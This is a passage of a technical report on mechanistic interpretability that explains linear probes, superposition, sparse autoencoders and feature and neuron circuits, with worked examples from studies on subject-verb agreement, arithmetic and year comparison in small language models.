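# Sparse autoencoder circuits for analysing formal reasoning in small language models

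## Background: probes, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and sparse autoencoder circuits are one of its tools. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output) as a short list of active features. A circuit links these features across the model's layers into a proposed explanation of one behaviour. This report concerns formal reasoning, which is derivation by exact rules, as in arithmetic, logic, or proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An older tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that recovers one property from the activations at one place in the model. Because a probe takes much less work, a circuit is worth building only if it can establish something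 that a probe can't.

Suppose a model should continue the text "A implies B. A. Therefore" with "B", and a probe at layer 8 can tell, on new prompts, whether the prompt asserted A. This shows that the information is present at layer 8, but not how it got there or whether anything after layer 8 depends on it. The model might just copy the letter after "implies", in which case it would also output "B" after "A implies B. C. Therefore".

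### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each token, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once from attention and once from a feed-forward block, the MLP. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out normalisation:

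$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

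Every step is an addition, so the vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. We can therefore ask how much a given component contributed to the logit of "B". Only attention moves information between token positions. In the implication prompt, the assertion of A comes a few tokens before "Therefore", so if the output depends on that assertion, some attention head must have moved it, or something computed from it, to the final position.

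### The linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property takes an activation vector $h$ and returns a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, from examples with known labels. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let $h = (1.5, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (2, 0, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w \cdot h = 3 + 0 - 0.5 = 2.5$, and adding $b$ gives 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt asserted A.

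The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard review of the method, treats this separation as the method's main limitation, because the probe's accuracy describes the activations but not the model's own predictions. Accuracy may also describe the activations poorly, because a flexible probe can memorise its training set. A common control is to train a second probe on random labels and report the difference between the two accuracies, known as selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to keep the probe linear.

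### Decodable, represented, used

People often run together three claims about a property such as "the prompt asserted A".

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the activations. Even this claim needs care, because a probe may pick up a correlate of the property instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that scores well only because the activations encode which word is present. A probe for "A is true" could likewise succeed by detecting that the letter A occurs twice.

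A stronger claim is that the model represents the property along a direction, so that the activation vector contains a fixed direction scaled by the strength of the property. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this claim, an activation is approximately a sum of such scaled directions. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A probe's weights don't have to match the direction along which the model represents a property. Suppose a model stores one property along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. To recover the strength of the first property exactly, whatever the strength of the second, a linear probe needs the weights $(1, -0.75)$, which cancel the second property's contribution. These weights point about 37 degrees away from the model's own direction for the first property.

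For explaining behaviour, the most important claim is that the model uses the property, but a probe can decode a property that has no effect on the model's answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical model whose correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and whose logits for classes 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z - 2$. The logit for class 1 is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, so a probe can recover $Z$ perfectly from it. Because that logit is always below 0, the model answers "class 0" every time and is wrong on half of all inputs.

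To test use, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of $h$ that lies along the probe's weights:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With the numbers above, $h \cdot w = 2.5$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$, so the edit subtracts half of $w$ and leaves $\tilde h = (0.5, -1, 1)$. Since $w \cdot \tilde h = 0$, the probe returns sigmoid(−1), about 0.27, for every input edited this way. If the model stops producing "B" when it continues from the edited vector, then something along $w$ mattered to the output. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Activation patching instead copies the activation, or only its component along $w$, from a prompt that asserts A into one that doesn't, and checks whether the output moves towards "B".

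*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between six levels of claim. The highest level is an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A probe on its own supports claims near the bottom of the scale. Feature circuits are meant to support claims near the top, but building one doesn't guarantee that it will.

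### Superposition

Single neurons are often poor units for describing a circuit because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each is strongly active on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were often present together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, which is called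 interference. Rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. Superposition also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because each of the two coordinate axes in a pentagon picks up a mixture of at least four features. Larger networks have room for many more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space increases exponentially with its dimension.

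Superposition also affects probes. Shi and colleagues analyse two on-off features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If each feature is independently present on 5% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 95% of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers at most 50%. A poor linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing.

How much of this applies to real language models is unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition, because rotating two orthogonal features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features even though each feature still has its own dimension.

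### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder, which computes feature activations $z$ from $h$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

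The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions, and there are usually several times as many of them as there are entries in $h$. Training lowers the average loss over a large collection of activations, without labels. The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the second term, the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most of them to zero. The columns are normally fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, without making $z$ sparser.

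As an example, a sparse autoencoder with three features in two dimensions might use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ in both its encoder and decoder, with all offsets zero. For $h = (2, 0.2)$, the three dot products are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so $z = (2, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns $\hat h = (2, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $(0, 0.2)$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24$.

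A circuit built from features has to account for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The sparsity penalty also tends to make activations systematically too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In this example, lowering the active feature from 2 to 1.95 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but cuts the loss to 0.2375.

Three variants are common in the literature. L1 SAEs use the penalty above, which causes shrinkage. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and pass any activation above it through unchanged.

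An SAE is often the wrong tool for detecting a property that a researcher can already name. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) discuss an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 did no better than classifiers trained directly on its activations. This is roughly what one would expect, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. The same authors argue that SAEs are worth using when the relevant concept is unknown in advance. In a reasoning task, such concepts are the intermediate quantities that a researcher didn't think to probe for.

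### Circuits

A list of active features only describes what the activations contain. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that it doesn't show how the model extracted those features or what it does with them. A circuit is meant to show both. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computation in which the nodes are components (attention heads, MLPs) or features, and the edges are the routes by which one node affects another.

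For the implication prompt, a candidate circuit might contain a feature that is active when the text states a rule from A to B, another that is active when the text asserts A, an attention head that brings both to the final position, and a late feature that raises the logit of "B". Each link is a prediction about the model's behaviour. For example, switching off the "A asserted" feature should weaken the late feature and thereby lower the logit of "B". Some circuits explain a behaviour over a whole dataset of prompts, while others explain it on a single prompt. Some take their nodes from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but stand in for an MLP.

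Researchers also check whether the proposed parts are enough by themselves. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, located a circuit of attention heads and MLPs for two-number arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, then replaced all activations outside it with averages over arithmetic prompts. The circuit's faithfulness, meaning the share of the full model's performance that it kept, was 96%, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

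### Why formal tasks, and why small models

Formal tasks remove several sources of doubt. Their labels are exact because a truth table settles whether B follows, whereas annotators may disagree about the tone of a film review. Minimal pairs are also easy to write. These are prompts that differ in a single token and have different correct answers, such as "A implies B. A." and "A implies B. C." Patching between the two isolates the effect of that token. Formal tasks also have known correct procedures, which suggest intermediate values to look for, such as the carry in addition.

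Small models take less computation to analyse, partly because their SAEs are smaller. An SAE with eight times as many features as the model has dimensions needs about 4 million weights per layer at width 512 and about 268 million at width 4,096, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. In the smallest models, researchers can even check every case. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 59. This task has only 3,481 different inputs, so they could compare their proposed formulas with all 205,379 output logits. However, a circuit found in a small model may not exist in a larger one, and Rai and colleagues note that if circuits do not carry over, each new model needs its own analysis.

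Knowing one correct algorithm for a task can also mislead researchers about which algorithm a network uses. Earlier work had found networks that add modular numbers like a clock, by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. Zhong and colleagues showed that a small change of architecture yields networks that also place the numbers on circles, but then average the two points and compute which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, a method called "pizza". For one such network, after its number vectors were reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Finding the circles alone would not have distinguished the two methods. Whether they count as different algorithms also depends on the level of description, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*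 (2025) presents both as versions of a more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders.

Ordinary language models can depart even further from textbook methods. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to recover the answer to an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3 8B, and these succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards. The probe results alone don't show how the model computes the answer. When the researchers examined individual neurons in the later MLPs, they found a large collection of crude rules rather than a single addition routine. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The model produces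 the correct answer because many such rules each add a little to its logit. The four models in the study have between 6 and 70 billion parameters, so much smaller models may work differently.

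## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M: linking SAE features by their causal effects

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a procedure for building circuits out of SAE features. They tried it on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model from a family released for research. After "The teachers", the model should prefer "are" to "is". This task involves grammar rather than formal reasoning, since the answer isn't reached by a derivation.

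Agreement still shares some useful properties with formal tasks. Each prompt has one correct verb form, and changing the number of the subject gives a minimal pair. The task is harder when other nouns stand between the subject and its verb. "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", although the nearest noun is plural. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, split the task into three steps: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and promote the matching verb form. A circuit for the implication prompt would need much the same steps, but it would store and carry the fact that the prompt asserted A instead of the subject's number.

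Marks and colleagues used four sentence types. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject ("The parents"). In the others, the verb comes inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

### The effect of one feature

The procedure starts from a clean prompt, such as "The teacher", and a corrupted prompt, such as "The teachers". It also uses a metric $m$, a number computed from the model's output. Here $m$ is $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$, which is negative when the model favours "is".

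Let $a$ be one activation inside the model, for instance the activation of one SAE feature at one token position. Its indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the clean prompt but a researcher overwrites $a$ with its value from the corrupted prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{clean} \mid a \leftarrow a_{corr}) - m(x_{clean})$$

This is activation patching applied to a single feature, and it requires a separate run of the model for every feature. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each SAE has 32,768 features, so there are more than 600,000 features to test, even before counting each token position separately.

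They therefore estimate the effect. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$ is the rate at which $m$ changes per unit of $a$, and multiplying it by the change in $a$ gives a linear estimate, known as attribution patching:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{clean}} (a_{corr} - a_{clean})$$

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, for all features at once.

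For example, suppose a "singular noun" feature has activation 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation lowers $m$ by 0.3. The estimated effect on $m$ is $-0.3 \times (0 - 4) = 1.2$. If $m$ was −2 on the clean prompt, so that "is" was about 7.4 times as likely as "are", the patch should raise $m$ to −0.8, making "is" only about 2.2 times as likely.

The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes at a constant rate between the two values. Suppose another feature also falls from 4 to 0, but the later layers respond only to its first 2 units of activation, each of which lowers $m$ by 1. The true effect of the patch is 2. But the gradient at activation 4 is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 and the feature is left out of the circuit.

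Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{ig}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{corr} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{clean} - a_{corr})}\right)(a_{corr} - a_{clean})$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$. For the saturating feature, the ten points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, ..., 3.6. The gradient is −1 at the five points below 2 and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.5 and the estimate is $-0.5 \times (0 - 4) = 2$, the correct value. This method takes more computation because the gradients for two nodes can't be computed in the same pass when one node is downstream of the other. When the researchers compared both estimates with true effects on 30 inputs, attribution patching was mostly accurate but gave values that were too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream,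 where integrated gradients did clearly better.

Both formulas contain the factor $a_{corr} - a_{clean}$, so a feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. In a formal task with the prompts "A implies B. A." and "A implies B. C.", a feature for the rule "A implies B" would have the same activation in both, because the rule comes before the token that differs. The procedure could find this feature only with another pair that changes the rule. When no suitable pair exists, Marks and colleagues instead measure the effect of setting each feature to zero. This can detect the rule feature, but it also detects anything else the model needs to produce any text.

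### Error nodes, edges and thresholds

The SAE reconstructions for Pythia-70M captured between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the site. Replacing the activations with these reconstructions would slightly damage the model, so the researchers keep the remainder $e$ and write each activation vector as $h = \hat h + e$, where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Inserting this sum leaves the model's output unchanged. They treat $e$ as a separate node, called the error node, and compute its indirect effect as they do for any feature. A large effect at an error node shows that the SAE has missed something important at that site. Nobody can interpret the node directly, because it is a vector of 512 numbers with no further breakdown.

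An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ gets a weight by the same reasoning, as a product of three factors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{corr} - u_{clean})$$

In the earlier example, the "singular noun" feature falls from 4 to 0. If each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later "singular verb expected" feature, and each unit of the later feature lowers $m$ by 0.4, the edge weight is $-0.4 \times 0.5 \times (-4) = 0.8$. So 0.8 of the first feature's estimated effect of 1.2 passes through the later feature, and the other 0.4 takes other routes.

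A feature in one layer's residual stream can affect a feature in the next layer's residual stream directly, or through the attention and MLP nodes in between. The graph already has edges for the indirect route, so the researchers subtract the indirect effect from the direct edge to avoid counting it twice.

The last step is to average the effects over the prompts and discard the small ones. In templated data, where each position plays the same role in every prompt, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. For the relative-clause circuit they interpret in detail, Marks and colleagues keep nodes with an estimated effect above 0.1 in absolute value, and edges above 0.01. An effect of 0.1 on this metric changes the odds between "are" and "is" by about 10%. Lower thresholds give larger circuits, so the size of a feature circuit depends partly on the thresholds the researcher chooses.

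### Faithfulness and completeness

Everything so far relies on estimates for single nodes, and a set of nodes that matter one at a time need not be enough together. To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset at that position, run the model, and measure $m$. They write $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the case in which every node takes its average value:

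$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model favours the correct verb by 3.0 on the log scale, the fully ablated model by 0.2, and the circuit alone by 2.3, then faithfulness is $2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75$. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, $M \setminus C$. Its ideal value is 0, because removing a complete circuit should leave the model unable to distinguish singular from plural.

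Three choices in this test limit what a high score means. The averages preserve whatever all the prompts share, such as a relative clause having just ended, so the score covers only the information that differs between prompts. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early features tend to respond to specific words and the held-out prompts contained different nouns. Finally, the test removes nodes and not edges, so a high score doesn't show that the arrows in the diagram are right.

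The circuits were small, with fewer than 100 nodes accounting for most of the model's performance on held-out prompts. When the researchers applied the same procedure to neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. The comparison isn't quite even, because one error node carries as much information as a whole vector of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated it without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Some of the computation evidently relied on information that the SAEs had missed.

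### What the interpreted circuit covers

A circuit's nodes must be labelled before anyone can read it, and labelling is slow. For their case study of agreement across a relative clause, the researchers therefore chose a threshold high enough to leave only 86 nodes. That circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so their written account describes nodes that preserve about a fifth of the model's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of it. That claim combines results from all four sentence types, which may hide large differences between them.

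In this account, the model uses two pathways. In the first, features in the embeddings and MLPs detect the number of the main subject and generally promote verbs of the same number. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause, and attention then moves it to the final position. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, so Pythia-70M seems to handle the two constructions almost identically.

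A probe at the end of the clause could have shown that the subject's number is decodable there. It would not have found the boundary features, because a researcher would have had to think of them first. Circuit analysis is meant to find such features, but the evidence here is weaker than the diagram suggests. The missing four-fifths of performance might come from more features of the same kinds or from something else entirely, and the faithfulness score can't distinguish between these. By the argument about equal activations above, the boundary features must also differ somewhat in activation between singular and plural subjects, or they could not have entered the circuit, so "boundary detector" is an incomplete description of them.

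The same paper includes a more practical test, called SHIFT, which uses a circuit to repair a linear probe. The researchers trained a probe on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set, its accuracy on profession was 61.9%, and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They then traced the circuit feeding the probe, which contained 67 features, inspected each one, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the probe raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a probe trained on balanced data.

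SHIFT needed features that a person can judge, but no labels that separate gender from profession. Using balanced labels to choose the 55 most gender-related features gave the same 88.5%, so the human judgements were about as good as that automatic selection. The researchers gave up on judging neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

### The same benchmark with MLP neurons

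For a while, the contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons was a good argument for SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the same agreement benchmark but a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. They found that a circuit of around 100 MLP neurons is enough to control the model's choice of verb, and that about 200 give almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Two changes produced this result.

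The first concerns what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had used the entries of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues used the entries of its intermediate vector, which is the usual meaning of "neuron". The nonlinear function applies to each intermediate entry separately, so these entries matter individually to the computation in a way that the output entries don't. When one intermediate neuron is active, the MLP's second matrix multiplies it by a column of weights, which changes nearly all of the 4,096 output entries. A computation that needs one neuron can therefore appear to need thousands of output entries. Switching to the intermediate vector, while still using integrated gradients to compute the scores, made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

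That left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. The researchers closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching, described in *RelP* (2025). It multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, as before, but computes the gradient in a version of the model that is linear around the current input. In this version, the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the slope of each nonlinear function are held constant.

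Llama's MLPs show why this helps. They use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = -1$, its output is about −0.27, but its gradient is only about 0.07. Multiplying input by gradient therefore attributes about −0.07 to the input, roughly a quarter of what it contributed. Relevance patching treats $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-1)$, about 0.27, as a fixed slope, so multiplying by the input gives exactly the function's output. It also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this study.

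Better attribution can help SAE features as well as neurons. *RelP* repeated the agreement experiments of Marks and colleagues and found that relevance patching improved the faithfulness of neuron circuits, and also of feature circuits without attention and MLP error nodes. In Llama, however, it helped only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream.

Yao and colleagues reported that in Pythia-1B, a smaller and older model than Llama, 18 MLP neurons and a single attention head capture the main channel for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The same circuit generalised to other sentence types and to text from Wikipedia. This suggests that such sparse circuits do not depend on Llama's size or architecture, although Arora and colleagues suggest that modern MLPs, which multiply two intermediate vectors together, may make neurons sparser than older designs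 do. Pythia-1B had learned the task within the first 2% of training, but the circuit kept changing long after that. Two attention heads carried the grammatical number early on, and a different one took over later.

Their most interesting result for the comparison with probes is that this head carries the subject's number along a single dimension. If so, a linear probe at the right place, together with a patching test along the same direction, would probably recover much of what matters about agreement in this model, because the subject's number is one bit moving along one main route. A circuit adds more when a task combines several intermediate values.

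### What remains of the case for SAEs

Small circuits are no longer a reason to prefer SAE features on this benchmark. SAEs also add a lot of overhead. The 19 used for Pythia-70M have about 640 million weights in total, roughly nine times as many as the model itself. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* identifies the need for an SAE at every attention, MLP and residual site as a serious obstacle in larger models.

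Readability is a better argument, although the evidence doesn't settle it. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of various units from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.3, and neurons from the corresponding neuron circuit averaged 30.2. But those neurons included entries of output vectors, which nobody should expect to be interpretable. A fair comparison would use the intermediate neurons. Arora and colleagues do present readable neurons in a different task, in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Arora and colleagues also admit that a reasonably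 comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

SAEs can also be applied to the residual stream and the attention outputs, which aren't made up of neurons. The architecture doesn't single out any of their entries, so describing them requires learned directions. Arora and colleagues' small circuits consist of MLP neurons, with attention left to work as usual. Such a circuit can show which neurons write the subject's number and which ones read it, but it doesn't break down the parts of the model that carry this information between them. This gap matters for tasks where the main difficulty is bringing the right premise to the right position.

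Arora and colleagues made progress on edges, which the original faithfulness test had ignored. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they removed connections instead of nodes and kept over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The edge weights therefore carry real information about the computation, although a graph with that many edges is too large for anyone to read.

### Do circuits describe a task?

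Faithfulness and completeness are averages over a dataset. A circuit can score well on both and still differ from the parts of the model that handle any particular prompt, or contain parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. None of their six tasks tests agreement, but two are formal: two-digit addition and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The others are indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the correct one of two names), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging halves of a science exam.

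For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's units by estimated effect and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency, which they call reuse, is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\mathrm{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

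To measure specificity, they set the activations in a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. A task's specificity gap is the drop in its accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If the gap is zero, the circuit is no more important to its own task than the other circuits are on average.

Circuits that were reused more across prompts were less specific to their task. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, scored with integrated gradients, had a median reuse of 88.6% but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of MLP neurons had a median reuse of 3.9% and a gap of 29.4 points. So the coarse circuits are stable because they contain much the same parts for every task, while the fine-grained ones are specific to their task but change from prompt to prompt.

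SAE features might have offered a way out, since each is supposed to stand for one meaningful thing. Li and Subramani repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B, for which ready-made SAEs exist:

| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Total in model | Average task circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap (share of baseline accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 | tens | 91–100%, depending on task | −0.2% |
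| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were as specific as neuron circuits, somewhat more consistent, and about a tenth of the size. Part of the difference in size comes from the set-up. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per prompt, but only the top 10% of the features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, about 1,100 to 3,100. Even so, removing 226 features did about as much task-specific damage as removing 2,242 neurons, so the feature circuits give a reader far fewer components to interpret. A larger dictionary, with 65,000 features per layer instead of 16,000, gave similar reuse on the three tasks they checked.

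These figures for feature circuits are provisional, partly because they come from one model. The SAEs also failed to reconstruct up to 53% of the variance in the residual stream on these prompts, and the experiments left that remainder in place whenever they removed a feature. The choice of attribution method matters a good deal too. Across the five models, neuron circuits found for the same task by integrated gradients and by relevance patching shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

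Low reuse also isn't always a defect of the circuit. In indirect object identification, removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. If Nikankin and colleagues are right that each neuron involved in arithmetic covers a limited range of operands or results, different sums should likewise use different neurons.

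SAE features differed most from neurons on addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. This task accounts for most of the overall difference between them. Removing the shared addition features reduced Gemma's accuracy on addition to zero. Boolean logic gave no comparable result, but Gemma answered only 51% of those true-or-false prompts correctly, so there was hardly any ability for a circuit to explain.

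## Comparing years in GPT-2 small: following a computation through MLP layers

In the agreement circuit for Pythia-70M, an edge records how much one SAE feature affected another on the prompts that Marks and colleagues tested. If an MLP lies between the two features, the edge doesn't show how the MLP turns one into the other. This is a serious limitation for arithmetic, where MLPs do much of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried to address this by replacing each MLP with a sparse substitute whose links can be computed from its weights. Their most detailed example is the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 120-million-parameter model, uses to choose a year later than a given year.

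### Why SAE features don't explain the MLP between them

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two SAE features before an MLP, and a feature after the MLP copies the output of a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 2)$. On a prompt with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the neuron is off and a small change in $a$ has no effect, so multiplying $a$ by its gradient gives an edge weight of 0. On a prompt with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the neuron is on and the same calculation gives 1. The edge weight differs even though the first feature has the same activation on both prompts. Averaging the two weights gives 0.5, which is wrong for both prompts.

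More generally, let $z$ be the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one, and $y$ the MLP's output. The edge weight is then

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on the state of every neuron that the earlier feature feeds into, and therefore on the rest of the prompt. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an SAE feature typically involves many of them. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. This result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would fail to activate it in another context.

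### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output instead of $x$ itself. If $z(x)$ contains its feature activations and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is its prediction, then

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The transcoder is also an MLP with one hidden layer, but that layer is much wider and few of its units are active at once. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features per layer, eight for every MLP neuron.

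A feature's encoder vector is its row of $W_{enc}$. Its decoder vector is its column of $W_{dec}$, which the feature adds to the residual stream when active.

### Links from the weights

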